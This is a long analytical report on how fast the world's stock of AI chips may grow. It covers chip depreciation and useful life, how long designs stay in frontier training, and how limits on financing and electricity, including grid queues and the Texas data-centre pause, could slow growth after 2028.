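A chip can stay in use beyond one product cycle because it can still earn more than it costs to run after a better chip goes on sale. Burry is right, though, that newer products reduce what an old chip can earn. Zeoli accepts a life of six years but criticises the equal yearly depreciation charges. He estimates that an H100 bought in the second half of 2023 earns about $101,000 after running costs over six years, half of it in the first two. Equal charges therefore overstate profit in the early years and understate it later.

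When a firm adds chips quickly, most of its chips are in their profitable early years, so depreciation takes a smaller share of the cash they generate. Zeoli calculates that depreciation takes 31 per cent of the net cash from a group of chips that grows by 50 per cent a year, but 40 per cent if the group stops growing. A slowdown would therefore reduce reported profit margins even if no chip failed or lost value sooner than expected.

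The outcome of this dispute matters less for the size of the chip stock than for investors, because a chip can be worth nothing in the accounts and still run at a profit. Even if Burry is right about the missing $176 billion, the A100 in the example would be profitable to run at any rent above 56 cents. Amazon's charges show that some equipment leaves service earlier than planned, but they don't separate AI chips from other hardware. The five or six years in the accounts are best read as a cautious estimate of how long most chips will run.

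### What owners and sellers say about old chips

Several companies have said that their old AI chips are still in heavy use. Google has reported full utilisation of TPUs that are seven or eight years old. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. In October 2026, Mark Zuckerberg said that an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier and that Meta would probably keep using its chips after writing them off (Feeley, 2026, *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*).

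All of these companies benefit if people believe that chips last. Nvidia can charge more for a long-lived product, and a cloud company or a firm such as Meta can defend its reported profits. Google doesn't reveal how many of its original TPUs are still running, so its statement could be true even if only a few are. Full utilisation doesn't prove that a chip earns enough to cover its running costs, since a company's own staff may use it without paying a market price.

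Amazon's statement is stronger because a single retired A100 server would disprove it. But Goedecke points out that Amazon might have kept unused A100s to replace broken ones. The oldest A100s were less than six years old at the time, so the claim supports a life of about six years, but not eight or ten.

Rental prices are better evidence than any of these statements, because customers are still paying them. They suggest that an owner with enough space and power would keep most chips for at least six years and perhaps for eight. In the example with flat shipments, keeping chips for eight years instead of six would raise the pre-control share at the start of 2033 from 17 to 24 per cent, close to the 25 per cent if no chips were retired.

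### How long chips train leading models

A chip can remain profitable long after it stops being useful for the largest training runs. Epoch AI measured how long chip designs stay useful for these runs by their "frontier lifespan", the time from a design's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. Epoch counted a model as frontier if it ranked among the ten largest by training computation when it came out, and matched 149 such models with 14 commercial chip designs.

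The analysis left out any chip design that had trained a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might still be using it. Of the gaps between frontier models trained on the same design, 95 per cent were shorter than seven months. This left five designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, with a median frontier lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

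Five designs are a small sample. Developers often publish a model weeks or months after training it, which makes the lifespans look slightly long. Leaving out designs still in use may make them look too short, because those designs could turn out to last the longest. Epoch also could not determine which chips trained nine of the frontier models.

Older chips drop out of leading training runs because those runs keep getting larger. A cluster big enough for a top-ten model one year is too small a few years later, and a developer who can buy newer chips has little reason to enlarge it with old ones. If the computing power behind leading models grows 4× a year, it increases about 220-fold in 3.9 years. At 2× a year, the same increase would take 7.8 years. Slower growth could therefore keep older designs in leading training runs for longer, and would double their frontier lifespan if this increase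 were all that mattered.

But chip designers can keep improving their products while total growth slows. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), notes that Nvidia used to release a new generation every two or three years and now releases one roughly every year. IFP expects this to shorten each design's time at the frontier. None of the designs in Epoch's sample has been through a long slowdown, so their lifespans can't show which effect would be stronger.

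### How the unit changes the weight of old chips

The pre-control share also depends on how analysts measure computing power. Peak 8-bit speed, the basis of H100-equivalents, gives older chips less weight than some other measures. In IFP's comparison, the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, offers 70 per cent of the 8-bit speed per dollar of the B300, a later Blackwell chip, but about the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read and write its memory, often limits inference because the chip spends more time fetching numbers than calculating with them.

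If a stock contains only these two kinds of chip and the older kind provides 30 per cent of the 8-bit speed, it provides 38 per cent of the memory bandwidth. The full stock of installed chips may not follow this pattern, because Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in total memory bandwidth at 4.1× a year in March 2026. That is faster than most estimates of growth in 8-bit speed, though the estimates may cover different periods.

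By some other measures, newer chips account for more of the stock. The B300 can do about three times as many operations per second in 4-bit as in 8-bit, while the H200 can't calculate in 4-bit and has to use 8-bit. If developers could use the B300's full 4-bit speed, the older chips' share of the same stock would drop from 30 per cent to about 13 per cent. The 4.6× growth in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* indicates that older chips also count for less than their H100e share in agentic inference. They could, however, count for more in simple inference limited by memory bandwidth.

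## If financing limits growth

Customers may want more compute than its suppliers can pay to install. In this scenario demand stays strong, but the money for chips and data centres stops multiplying. Growth in shipments is roughly the product of two factors:

growth in computing power shipped = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that price-performance, the computing power bought per dollar, has historically improved by about 30 per cent a year. At that rate, spending must grow about 1.9× a year for shipments to grow 2.5×. If spending stays level, shipments grow only 1.3× a year, entirely because of better chips.

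### Why recent growth needs ever more money

The leading AI developers' compute can grow faster than the world's total only until they use most of the world's chips. You's essay of May 2026 illustrates how soon that could happen. He estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic used 15 to 20 per cent of all running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start with 20 per cent and quadruple their compute every year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in 2.5 years and reaches about 80 per cent in five.

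To keep growing their compute 4× a year, the developers would then need total compute to grow just as fast. You calculates that spending would have to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. His figure for price-performance implies a steeper rise of about 3.1× a year (4 ÷ 1.3), which would take spending to $3.1 trillion after one year and $9.5 trillion after two. Over those two years, spending would rise from almost 1 per cent of the world's current annual output to about 9 per cent. You thinks such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the whole economy dramatically.

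He still expects progress. The stock of compute would keep growing even if spending stayed flat, and he expects chips to improve and companies to train new models with the compute they already have.

The developers have kept up their pace since. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4× a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's 3×. Spending overstates growth in compute when rents rise, and rents for AI chips rose about 30 per cent in the first months of 2026. Dividing by 1.3 to adjust for this gives compute growth of about 3.1× a year for Anthropic and 2.3× for OpenAI. The world's total is growing 2.6× a year, so Anthropic is still growing faster than the total, while OpenAI's share of it may no longer be rising.

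### Longer projects and cautious investors

In September 2025 Epoch AI gave a different reason to expect a slowdown. Nobody knows how much a vastly larger computing system would earn, so investors prefer to multiply compute by ten and see what the result earns before deciding on the next step. Each step also takes longer than the one before. Epoch calls the time from planning a project to deploying the finished model the lead time, and estimates it from the task that takes longest at each scale.

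| One developer's investment in compute | Slowest task | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data centre | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data centre or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

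On these figures, every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year of delay. Epoch applied this to OpenAI, which then had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing about 2.2× a year. At that pace, OpenAI would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. Because the delays accumulate from step to step, Epoch expected OpenAI to reach that level around 2035 instead, with average growth of about 1.5× a year.

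Epoch also listed reasons for doubt. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days, when a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Developers can apply for permits before they have the money, and a government could pay for a crash programme. Better ways of measuring what AI is worth might let investors decide before a model is deployed. Epoch allowed that the true effect might be only half its estimate.

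So far investors have waited less than Epoch expected. Epoch took its 2.2× figure from OpenAI's spending on compute, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025 and has since grown 3× a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, builders now take the largest sites from empty land to operation in under two years. Companies also commit money long before they see results. By mid-2026 the largest cloud companies had signed about $1 trillion of data-centre leases that had not yet begun, according to estimates by the credit-rating agency Moody's, cited in Key4biz's *Big Tech, la corsa all'AI vale oltre 1.000 miliardi nel 2027* (2026).

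The longest delays in the table are still untested because they concern new chip factories for investments of around $300 billion. There are already signs of delays at the current scale of investment. Microsoft spent $45.2 billion in the third quarter of 2026 instead of the planned $50 billion. udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports Microsoft's explanation that outside suppliers delivered computing capacity late.

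### Nesov's forecast of a slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from the cost of individual training systems. It starts with the roughly 24,000 A100s that trained GPT-4 in 2022. The site that OpenAI's partners were building in Abilene, Texas, was to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with about 160 times the computing power of the GPT-4 system. That is growth of 3.55× a year. Better price-performance accounted for only about 1.4× a year, and larger budgets for most of the rest.

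Nesov estimated that the Abilene system cost $22–28 billion and that the cost of leading systems was growing 2.35× a year. At that rate, a leading system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which he considered "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030. He did not think anyone would pay that much unless AI had become far more capable by then. If budgets stayed level, growth in compute would drop to 1.4× a year. Leading systems would become about 2,000 times more powerful between 2022 and 2028, but the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050.

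Readers disagreed about how sharp the drop would be. One expected growth of 1.56× a year, with chip production growing 1.3× and hardware improving 1.2×. Another pointed out that Nvidia's profit margins would shrink, which could make data centres with its chips 30 to 60 per cent cheaper. Nesov replied that such a price cut could happen only once and would shorten the 22 years by less than three.

Recent data support the trend before the predicted break. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest single data centre has been doubling every seven months, or about 3.3× a year. Its power capacity doubles every ten months, or about 2.3× a year, close to Nesov's figure for growth in cost. Epoch puts the upfront cost of a data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, Nesov's 2028 system would need about 3.7 gigawatts and the 2030 system about 20. The predicted break is still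 in the future, and it concerns one developer's largest system. The world's stock of AI compute could keep growing quickly if many developers bought systems of the same size.

### Spending overtakes cash flow

Five American companies pay for most of the construction: Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Oracle. The industry calls them hyperscalers because they run the largest cloud data centres. For years they covered their capital spending with operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before it invests. But from 2023 to early 2026 their capital spending grew about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow grew 23 per cent. Epoch AI calculated in June 2026 that capital spending would catch up with operating cash flow around the third quarter of that year.

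PYMNTS Intelligence's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) adds up the five companies' latest quarterly filings and finds $230.4 billion of capital spending, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. That was $31.8 billion more than the cash their operations generated, and only Microsoft generated enough to cover its spending. Advisor Perspectives (2026) finds that spending overtook operating cash slightly earlier, in the second quarter. On Epoch's trend, spending would have overtaken operating cash in early 2027 at Alphabet and in the third quarter of 2027 at Meta, but it had already done so at both companies by the third quarter of 2026.

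All five companies remain profitable despite the crossover, as they record the cost of new chips only gradually, through depreciation. While spending was well below cash flow, it could grow three times as fast as cash flow by taking up a larger share of it. That share has now passed 100 per cent, so without savings or outside money, spending can grow only as fast as cash flow. At that rate, 23 per cent a year, computing power shipped would grow about 1.6× a year (1.23 × 1.3).

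### What lenders charge

Outside money has been plentiful. The Decoder reports that Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares. According to *KI-Anleihen* (2026), an article on the German finance site aktiencheck.de, the rating agency Fitch counts about $277 billion of bonds sold by the five hyperscalers in 2026 up to 11 November. They sold $108 billion in 2025 and under $50 billion a year before that. Fitch expects them to sell about $280 billion in 2027 if they borrow a quarter of what they spend. Goldman Sachs expects them to borrow 35 per cent.

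Lenders are also charging more. In November a Meta bond due in 2056 paid 2.2 percentage points more than US government bonds, 0.9 points more than a similar Meta bond had paid in April. A company like Meta can afford this. An extra 0.9 points on the $25 billion of dollar bonds Meta sold that month comes to $225 million a year, and Meta plans to spend at least $135 billion on capital projects in 2026.

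Credit conditions are much harder for neoclouds, the smaller companies that rent out AI chips and buy many of them with borrowed money. A CoreWeave bond due in 2032 fell to 75 per cent of its face value. Insuring CoreWeave's debt against default cost about 13 per cent of the insured sum per year, compared with 3.6 per cent for Oracle. The rating agency S&P expects credit to remain available in 2027, but weaker borrowers may pay more and lose access sooner (EconoTimes, *S&P Warns AI Buildout Could Raise Credit Risks in 2027*, 2026).

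If the neoclouds could no longer borrow, the direct effect on world AI capital spending would be small. UBS estimates that they account for 8 per cent of it, while Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, account for 80 per cent. The indirect effect would add to this, because Microsoft and others rent capacity from the neoclouds. But a general slowdown would require the largest companies to limit their spending, either because lenders refused them or their shareholders objected.

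### Signs of a peak

In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies wrote that the boom in AI capital spending "may have peaked, or at least commenced a mid-cycle correction", according to The Tribune (2026). Jefferies pointed to rising borrowing costs and a growing reluctance to fund AI investments, and thought that spending in 2027 could fall short of analysts' expectations. But its figures still showed rapid growth in the third quarter, when Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta spent $202 billion, 108 per cent more than a year earlier.

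Bank of America's November survey of fund managers provides similar evidence. Of the respondents, 52 per cent expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capital spending within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies to increase capital spending, the smallest share since May 2020. These figures reflect investors' expectations and preferences, and one company could cut its budget while total spending kept rising. Lower spending also need not mean a lack of money, as Microsoft's shortfall in the third quarter shows.

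The demand this scenario assumes existed in 2026. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens, the pieces of text that language models process, was growing 3–4× a year, while demand for them was growing about 10×. Epoch warns that the two figures are hard to compare. PYMNTS Intelligence surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget.

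### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Most forecasts still show strong growth in 2027, but they count different companies. The market-research firm TrendForce includes four Chinese companies along with the five hyperscalers, and expects the nine to spend $957 billion in 2026 and 60 per cent more in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). UBS instead forecasts total AI capital spending of $1 trillion in 2026, $1.4 trillion in 2027 and $1.5 trillion in 2028, according to Asianet Newsable (2026). S&P's figures come from Sina's *标普：超大规模云服务商AI基础设施投资2027年将超1.3万亿美元* (2026). The average of analysts' forecasts for the five hyperscalers, which Fitch cites, appears in another aktiencheck.de article, also called *KI-Anleihen* (2026).

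| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts' average | Five hyperscalers | $772 billion | $1.13 trillion |
| Moody's | Five hyperscalers and CoreWeave | Over $800 billion | Over $1 trillion |
| S&P | Five hyperscalers and SpaceX | – | Over $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | Five hyperscalers, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | $957 billion | About $1.53 trillion |
| UBS | AI capital spending as a whole | $1 trillion | $1.4 trillion |

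Jefferies cites a lower analysts' average of $1.04 trillion for 2027, but only because it leaves out Oracle. Teleborsa's *Fitch* (2026) reports that Fitch also expects a peak of about $3 trillion in 2027, but that sum covers a global group of companies from many industries, so it is weak evidence about AI chips.

Part of the growth in spending will go on higher prices. TrendForce expects revenue from AI servers to rise more than 90 per cent in 2027 but the number of servers to rise only about 36 per cent, so the average price of a server would rise by about 40 per cent. New servers are also more powerful. If the computing power shipped grew 2.5×, buyers would get 30 per cent more computing power per dollar. If shortages, especially of memory, raised prices enough to cancel that improvement, the computing power shipped would grow only 1.9×.

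UBS's forecast for 2028 is the more important one for a rule that begins that year. UBS expects spending to rise just 7 per cent, after 40 per cent in 2027. Other forecasters also expect a pause around then. According to Peters (2026), in *استمرار التشاؤم تجاه أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي غير مبرر*, JPMorgan's private bank expects the hyperscalers' cash flow after capital spending to reach its low point in 2027 and turn positive in 2028, partly because spending will grow more slowly. S&P doesn't expect that recovery until 2029.

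Forecasts have repeatedly been too low, though. The Next Web (2026) reports that in January 2026 analysts expected about $485 billion of AI capital spending that year, and by July they expected about $730 billion. UBS has just raised its forecasts for 2026 and 2027, and TrendForce raised its 2027 growth forecast from 50 to 60 per cent. Flat spending in 2028 is therefore plausible but far from certain.

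### How Anthropic borrowed $50 billion

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, provides the strongest evidence that money need not run out soon. In November 2025, Anthropic announced plans to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Hutcheson traced nearly $50 billion of debt that investors have since provided.

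Most of the financing pays for chips. A company set up for the purpose borrows $34.5 billion, buys more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. Broadcom, which supplies the TPUs, has promised to cover losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a reported limit of $29 billion. Lenders charge 5.75 per cent on the largest part of the debt that Broadcom supports and 8.5 per cent on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. The difference between these rates overstates the value of Broadcom's promise, because the lenders it covers are also repaid first.

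The rest of the debt, about $15.2 billion, pays for data centres at five sites. The cloud company Fluidstack will rent these buildings and supply the capacity to Anthropic, and Google has agreed to cover part of the losses if Fluidstack stops paying. Lenders still charge 7.75 per cent interest on the debt for one of the sites, Lake Mariner.

Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leading developers' compute. The $4.5 billion lent without support shows that some investors will take the risk of lending to Anthropic directly. But that is only 13 per cent of the money for chips, and extending the arrangement would put more strain on the companies behind it. Broadcom and its financial partners, Apollo and Blackstone, want to finance more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. If each gigawatt needed a promise of up to $29 billion, Broadcom's exposure could approach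 $580 billion before any repayments. Google's parent already spends more than its operations generate. Hutcheson's study also dates from August 2026, before borrowing costs rose that autumn.

### Shipments when spending stays flat

If spending on AI chips stays at its 2027 level and price-performance improves 30 per cent a year, shipments grow 1.3× a year, as in the earlier arithmetic. They rise from 60 units in 2027 to 78, 101 and 132 in the following three years. If no chips retire, the stock grows from 100 units at the start of 2028 to 178, 279 and 411 at the start of the next three years. Its annual growth slows from 1.78× in the first year to 1.47× in the third.

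| Assumption from 2028 | Shipped in 2028 | Shipped in 2029 | Shipped in 2030 | Stock at the start of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat spending, price-performance up 20% a year | 72 | 86 | 104 | 362 |
| Flat spending, price-performance up 30% a year | 78 | 101 | 132 | 411 |
| Flat spending, price-performance up 40% a year | 84 | 118 | 165 | 466 |
| Spending up 23% a year, price-performance up 30% | 96 | 153 | 245 | 595 |
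| Shipments keep growing 2.5× a year | 150 | 375 | 938 | 1,563 |

The choice between 20 and 40 per cent matters much less than whether spending keeps growing. Spending at UBS's forecast for 2028 would give 84 units that year, close to the flat path. Spending would have to fall by about 23 per cent for shipments to stop growing, since 0.77 × 1.3 is about 1.

Chip purchases could hold up better than total spending. Microsoft put about 75 per cent of its capital spending into short-lived equipment such as chips in the third quarter of 2026, up from 50 per cent a year earlier. A company that stopped constructing new buildings could make the same shift and buy more chips from a flat budget, until it ran out of space and power. If chips' share of spending rose from two-thirds to three-quarters in 2028, shipments that year would be 88 units instead of 78. Chip makers might also cut prices to keep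 sales up. A one-time cut of 30 per cent would raise shipments from 78 units to 111. Each change would raise the level of shipments once, and growth would then return to 1.3×.

### Why owners would keep their old chips

When finance is short, owners are less likely to replace working chips. They can still rent out old chips while customers are waiting. Fewer new chips arrive that need the space, and those that do are more expensive to finance.

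Whether an owner should replace an A100 with a new H100 depends partly on the interest rate. In the earlier comparison, the H100 cleared $3,400 a year at the spot price with 10 per cent interest, against $2,800 for the A100 at the lowest rent. Each extra percentage point of interest adds about $200 a year to the cost of the H100. At 13 per cent the two chips clear the same amount, and at 15 per cent the H100 clears $2,400, so the owner does better to keep the A100. Rates this high are realistic for weak borrowers. CoreWeave's bond pays 9.625 per cent of its face value, which at the November price gives a buyer a yearly return of nearly 13 per cent.

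Higher rents alone wouldn't keep old chips in use. A 10 per cent increase would add about $630 a year to an A100's rental income and about $1,700 to an H100's, making replacement more attractive to anyone who can pay for it. A cash-rich hyperscaler might still replace old chips where space is scarce, while a neocloud with the same chips would keep them.

Even if an owner went bankrupt, few chips would leave the stock. Lenders often hold the chips as security and can recover money only by renting them out or selling them. If Anthropic stops paying, for example, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale. Most retirements in this scenario would therefore come from chip failures. If 1 per cent failed each year, 97 of the 100 pre-control units would still be running at the start of 2031.

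## If electricity limits growth

In this scenario buyers can pay for new chips but can't get enough electricity to run them. A newer chip would do more computation with the same power, so the owner of a full data centre may gain by replacing an old chip that still works and earns money. The pre-control share depends heavily on how often owners do this.

### What a chip needs before it can run

An AI data centre needs power plants to generate its electricity, transmission lines to carry it to the area, a connection to the grid, transformers to lower the voltage, and cooling to remove the heat. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the chips take only about 40 per cent of the power in an AI data centre, and the rest goes to other equipment and cooling.

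Several of these steps take longer than building the data centre. The turbine and transformer figures below come from *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter on a 2026 report by the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. The range for transmission lines comes from the IEA's 2025 report.

| What the site needs | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Gas turbine for a new power plant | About 5 years |
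| New transmission line, advanced economies | 4–8 years |
| Grid connection for a new US power plant | 55 months (median, 2023) |
| Transformer | 2–3 years |
| Very large data centre, including its cooling | Under 2 years |

These tasks can overlap, so the longest one sets the date. A site near an existing power plant with spare lines can skip the slowest ones.

Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026) explains why connections take so long in the United States. A grid operator first simulates the network at peak demand to see which parts a new project would overload. It quotes the developer a price for the upgrades, and the developer decides whether to continue. A second study works out how to make the physical connection, at a further price. The utility starts on the upgrades only after the two sides sign an agreement. If a developer drops out, the operator may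 have to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue, because the original studies assumed upgrades that nobody will now build. Developers have withdrawn 72 per cent of the requests made since 2000. The median wait for power plants is 55 months, up from less than 20 in 2005. Data centres join a separate queue that works in much the same way.

### Forecasts to 2030

Forecasts of data-centre power differ in which sites they cover and what they measure. Some cover all data centres, including those that run websites and company software, while others cover only AI. Some give capacity, the most power the sites can draw at once, in gigawatts, while others give annual electricity use in terawatt-hours (TWh). A site that draws one gigawatt continuously for a year uses 8.76 TWh.

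The main forecasts come from the market-research firm Gartner (2026), the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, and *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), by the American electricity research institute EPRI and Epoch AI. Enlit, a trade publication, reports the IEA's 2030 figure for AI. The growth rates are calculated from the start and end values.

| Forecaster | What it counts | 2025 | 2030 | Growth per year |
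|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | All data centres, capacity | 104 GW | 290 GW | 23% |
| Gartner | All data centres, energy used | 447 TWh | Over 1,200 TWh | 22% |
| IEA | All data centres, energy used | 485 TWh | 950 TWh | 14% |
| IEA | AI-focused data centres, energy used | About 155 TWh | 465 TWh | 25% |
| EPRI and Epoch AI | AI in the US, capacity | 5 GW | Over 50 GW | 58% |

For the world, Epoch AI considers more than 100 GW of AI capacity plausible by 2030.

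Gartner and the IEA give similar figures for 2025, but their forecasts end at least 250 TWh apart. The IEA's central forecast allows for shortages of equipment and grid connections, which is why it has barely changed since 2025 despite the surge in investment. Gartner warns that the grid won't be able to power all the data centres that companies will want to build, so its figure is closer to a forecast of demand. EPRI and Epoch AI extrapolate from chip deliveries, capital spending and data-centre construction, without modelling the limits on supply in detail.

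The forecasts for AI alone are closer than they look in the table, because EPRI's growth of 58 per cent a year starts from a low estimate for 2025. The US figure of 5 GW implies about 10 GW worldwide if the US has half of world capacity, as Epoch AI assumed. At EPRI's rate, that would reach about 100 GW in five years. But a few months later Epoch AI put the world total at about 30 GW for the last quarter of 2025. Companies could hardly have built that much so quickly, and the difference is probably due in large part to a revised estimate. Growing from 30 to 100 GW in five years takes only 27 per cent a year, close to the IEA's 25 per cent.

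Either rate would sharply slow the growth of AI compute. If new chips improve 1.4× a year in computing power per watt, a stock of compute that grows 2.5× a year needs about 1.8× as much power each year (2.5 ÷ 1.4). Starting from 30 GW at the end of 2025, it would need roughly 545 GW five years later, nearly twice Gartner's forecast for all data centres. With 100 GW in 2030, compute would have grown about 1.8× a year instead.

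Much of the growth may also come before 2028. The IEA found that AI-focused data centres used 50 per cent more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Gartner expects the electricity consumption of AI servers to rise 84 per cent in 2026 and 48 per cent in 2027. If consumption in the IEA's category grew 50 per cent in each of those two years but only tripled between 2025 and 2030, it would grow 10 per cent a year from 2028 to 2030. The 20 per cent growth in the worked example below lies between that figure and the five-year averages.

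### Texas and other local limits

Governments have begun to limit new data centres directly. On 3 August 2026 Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, told state regulators to stop connecting new data centres to the grid until they had audited all the projects waiting to join it. Each developer must disclose information including its financing, owners, power and water use, and any on-site power plants, according to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026). ERCOT, which runs the main Texas grid, also postponed "Batch Zero", its first joint study of how much power to give a group of large projects.

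The order applied to data centres of every type and size in ERCOT's queue. It may not cover sites that generate all their own power or the roughly 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region, according to National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections And Calls For Verification* (2026).

In September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits for data centres. *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that the state resumed normal permit reviews on 16 November. The grid freeze continued because the audit was unfinished. ERCOT planned to complete it by 10 December and present it to the Public Utility Commission on 17 December, according to *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (KEDT, 2026). By 3 December, 95 per cent of the projects had answered ERCOT's questions.

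The pause on approvals may outlast the audit. Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027. She campaigned on keeping approvals frozen until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

Texas is large enough for the pause to matter. Data from S&P Global imply that the state's data centres drew about 10 GW from the grid in 2025, or 15 per cent of the US total, and the firm expected 36 per cent growth in 2026. But the pause has stopped far less than the size of the queue suggests. Developers had asked ERCOT for 474 GW, over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met, and about 90 per cent of that was for data centres. Ten months earlier, data centres in the queue had totalled 143.5 GW. The chairman of the Public Utility Commission, Thomas Gleeson, expects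 that much of the load will never arrive. Most of these projects would have waited years for new lines anyway, so a few months' pause delays them only slightly.

New York had already imposed a year-long halt in July, according to IBTimes UK's *Texas 'AI Epicentre' Pauses Data Center Connections as ERCOT Queue Tops 1,800*. The IEA noted in 2025 that several jurisdictions had paused new data centres while grid operators worked through their backlogs. If only a few places close to new data centres, developers can build elsewhere. The world's stock of AI compute would grow noticeably more slowly only if many of the best sites closed at once or stayed closed for years.

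### Paying to get around the limit

*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, treats electricity as the tightest limit on American computing power. But in December 2025, Anson Ho, Yafah Edelman and colleagues at Epoch AI argued that power is less of a bottleneck than most people think.

The main reason to doubt that electricity limits growth is that it is cheap compared with the chips it runs. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a gigawatt used all year costs $876 million. A gigawatt of data centre and chips costs $38 billion, or $7.6 billion a year over five years, without interest, so electricity is about a tenth of the total annual cost. Tripling its price would add about $1.75 billion a year, much less than the cost of leaving finished equipment idle for a year. An AI company can therefore afford power at prices that would force a factory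 to close.

Companies can use that money to generate power on site. When xAI opened its Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 megawatts, and the company installed 422 megawatts of gas turbines. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, IEA, 2026) puts the American pipeline of on-site gas plants for data centres at 47 gigawatts. But developers have started clearing land or building for only about a fifth of these projects.

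A site without a grid connection also needs spare turbines for breakdowns and for sudden swings in the chips' power use. The IEA calculates that developers have to install 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre needs. Orders for gas turbines rose 70 per cent in 2025, and a developer who orders one now may wait longer for it than for a grid connection. The IEA expects on-site gas to supply 15 to 27 GW of data centres by 2030. Even if AI used all of it, it would cover only a fifth to two-fifths of the growth from 30 to 100 GW.

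Flexible demand could make more electricity available. Hyperdimensional's *Out of Thin Air* points out that the grid has more supply than it needs most of the time, because its builders planned for the hottest and coldest days. In 2024, 42 per cent of ERCOT's capacity went unused for half the time. A data centre that agreed to switch off at the worst peaks could connect before the utility finished its upgrades. If it shut down for 100 hours a year, it would lose just over 1 per cent of its computing time. A 2025 Texas law already requires large new users to accept being cut off in an emergency. Batteries could keep some sites running through brief power cuts.

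AI companies can't easily outbid others for grid connections, because American grid operators mostly hand them out in order of application and charge almost nothing for a place in the queue. *Works in Progress* proposes auctioning connections so that the most valuable projects connect first. Auctions would move AI companies ahead of less valuable or speculative projects, though they would not get power lines built any sooner. The IEA expects all data centres to use only about 3 per cent of the world's electricity in 2030, so AI could grow a great deal by outbidding other users of electricity.

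However, the more AI companies pay to outbid others for scarce electricity, the more likely those others are to demand political limits on data centres. In 2025, electricity suppliers on PJM, the largest American grid, paid $14.7 billion to secure enough power plants for their customers, up from $2.2 billion a year earlier. Abbott acted against data centres in Texas partly out of concern about household bills.

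The recent record mostly supports the view that companies can find power, though with delays. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, expected to have 1.2 GW running for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, by mid-2026, according to The Information. By 10 September its customer Oracle had received six of the eight buildings. Epoch AI estimates that the last two started up around 1 November, about four months late. Kern gives no reason for the delay, so it is weak evidence about electricity. But power did affect the site. Transformers were so scarce that an OpenAI manager had considered having the company assemble its own. Oracle had once talked of up to 20 buildings there, but the grid can supply only eight until new lines are ready, which will take several years.

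Even so, S&P Global found that the grid power supplied to American data centres, including those that mine cryptocurrency, rose 25 per cent in 2025 to about 64.4 GW, above the 58 GW it had forecast in the middle of that year. The IEA's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. Companies have so far found power for this growth, but many of the easiest sites and spare turbines are now taken. A new power line can take four to eight years to complete, so work on one needed by 2030 should already be under way.

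### Two paths for the same power

Suppose that from 2028 the power for AI grows only 20 per cent a year. Let the 100 units of chips installed on 1 January use 100 units of power. The limit then leaves room for another 20 units of power in 2028, 24 in 2029 and 28.8 in 2030. New chips do 1.4 times as much per watt as the installed ones in the first year, 1.96 times in the second and 2.74 times in the third. If every old chip keeps its place, shipments are

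- 2028: 20 × 1.4 = 28 units
- 2029: 24 × 1.96 = 47 units
- 2030: 28.8 × 2.74 = 79 units

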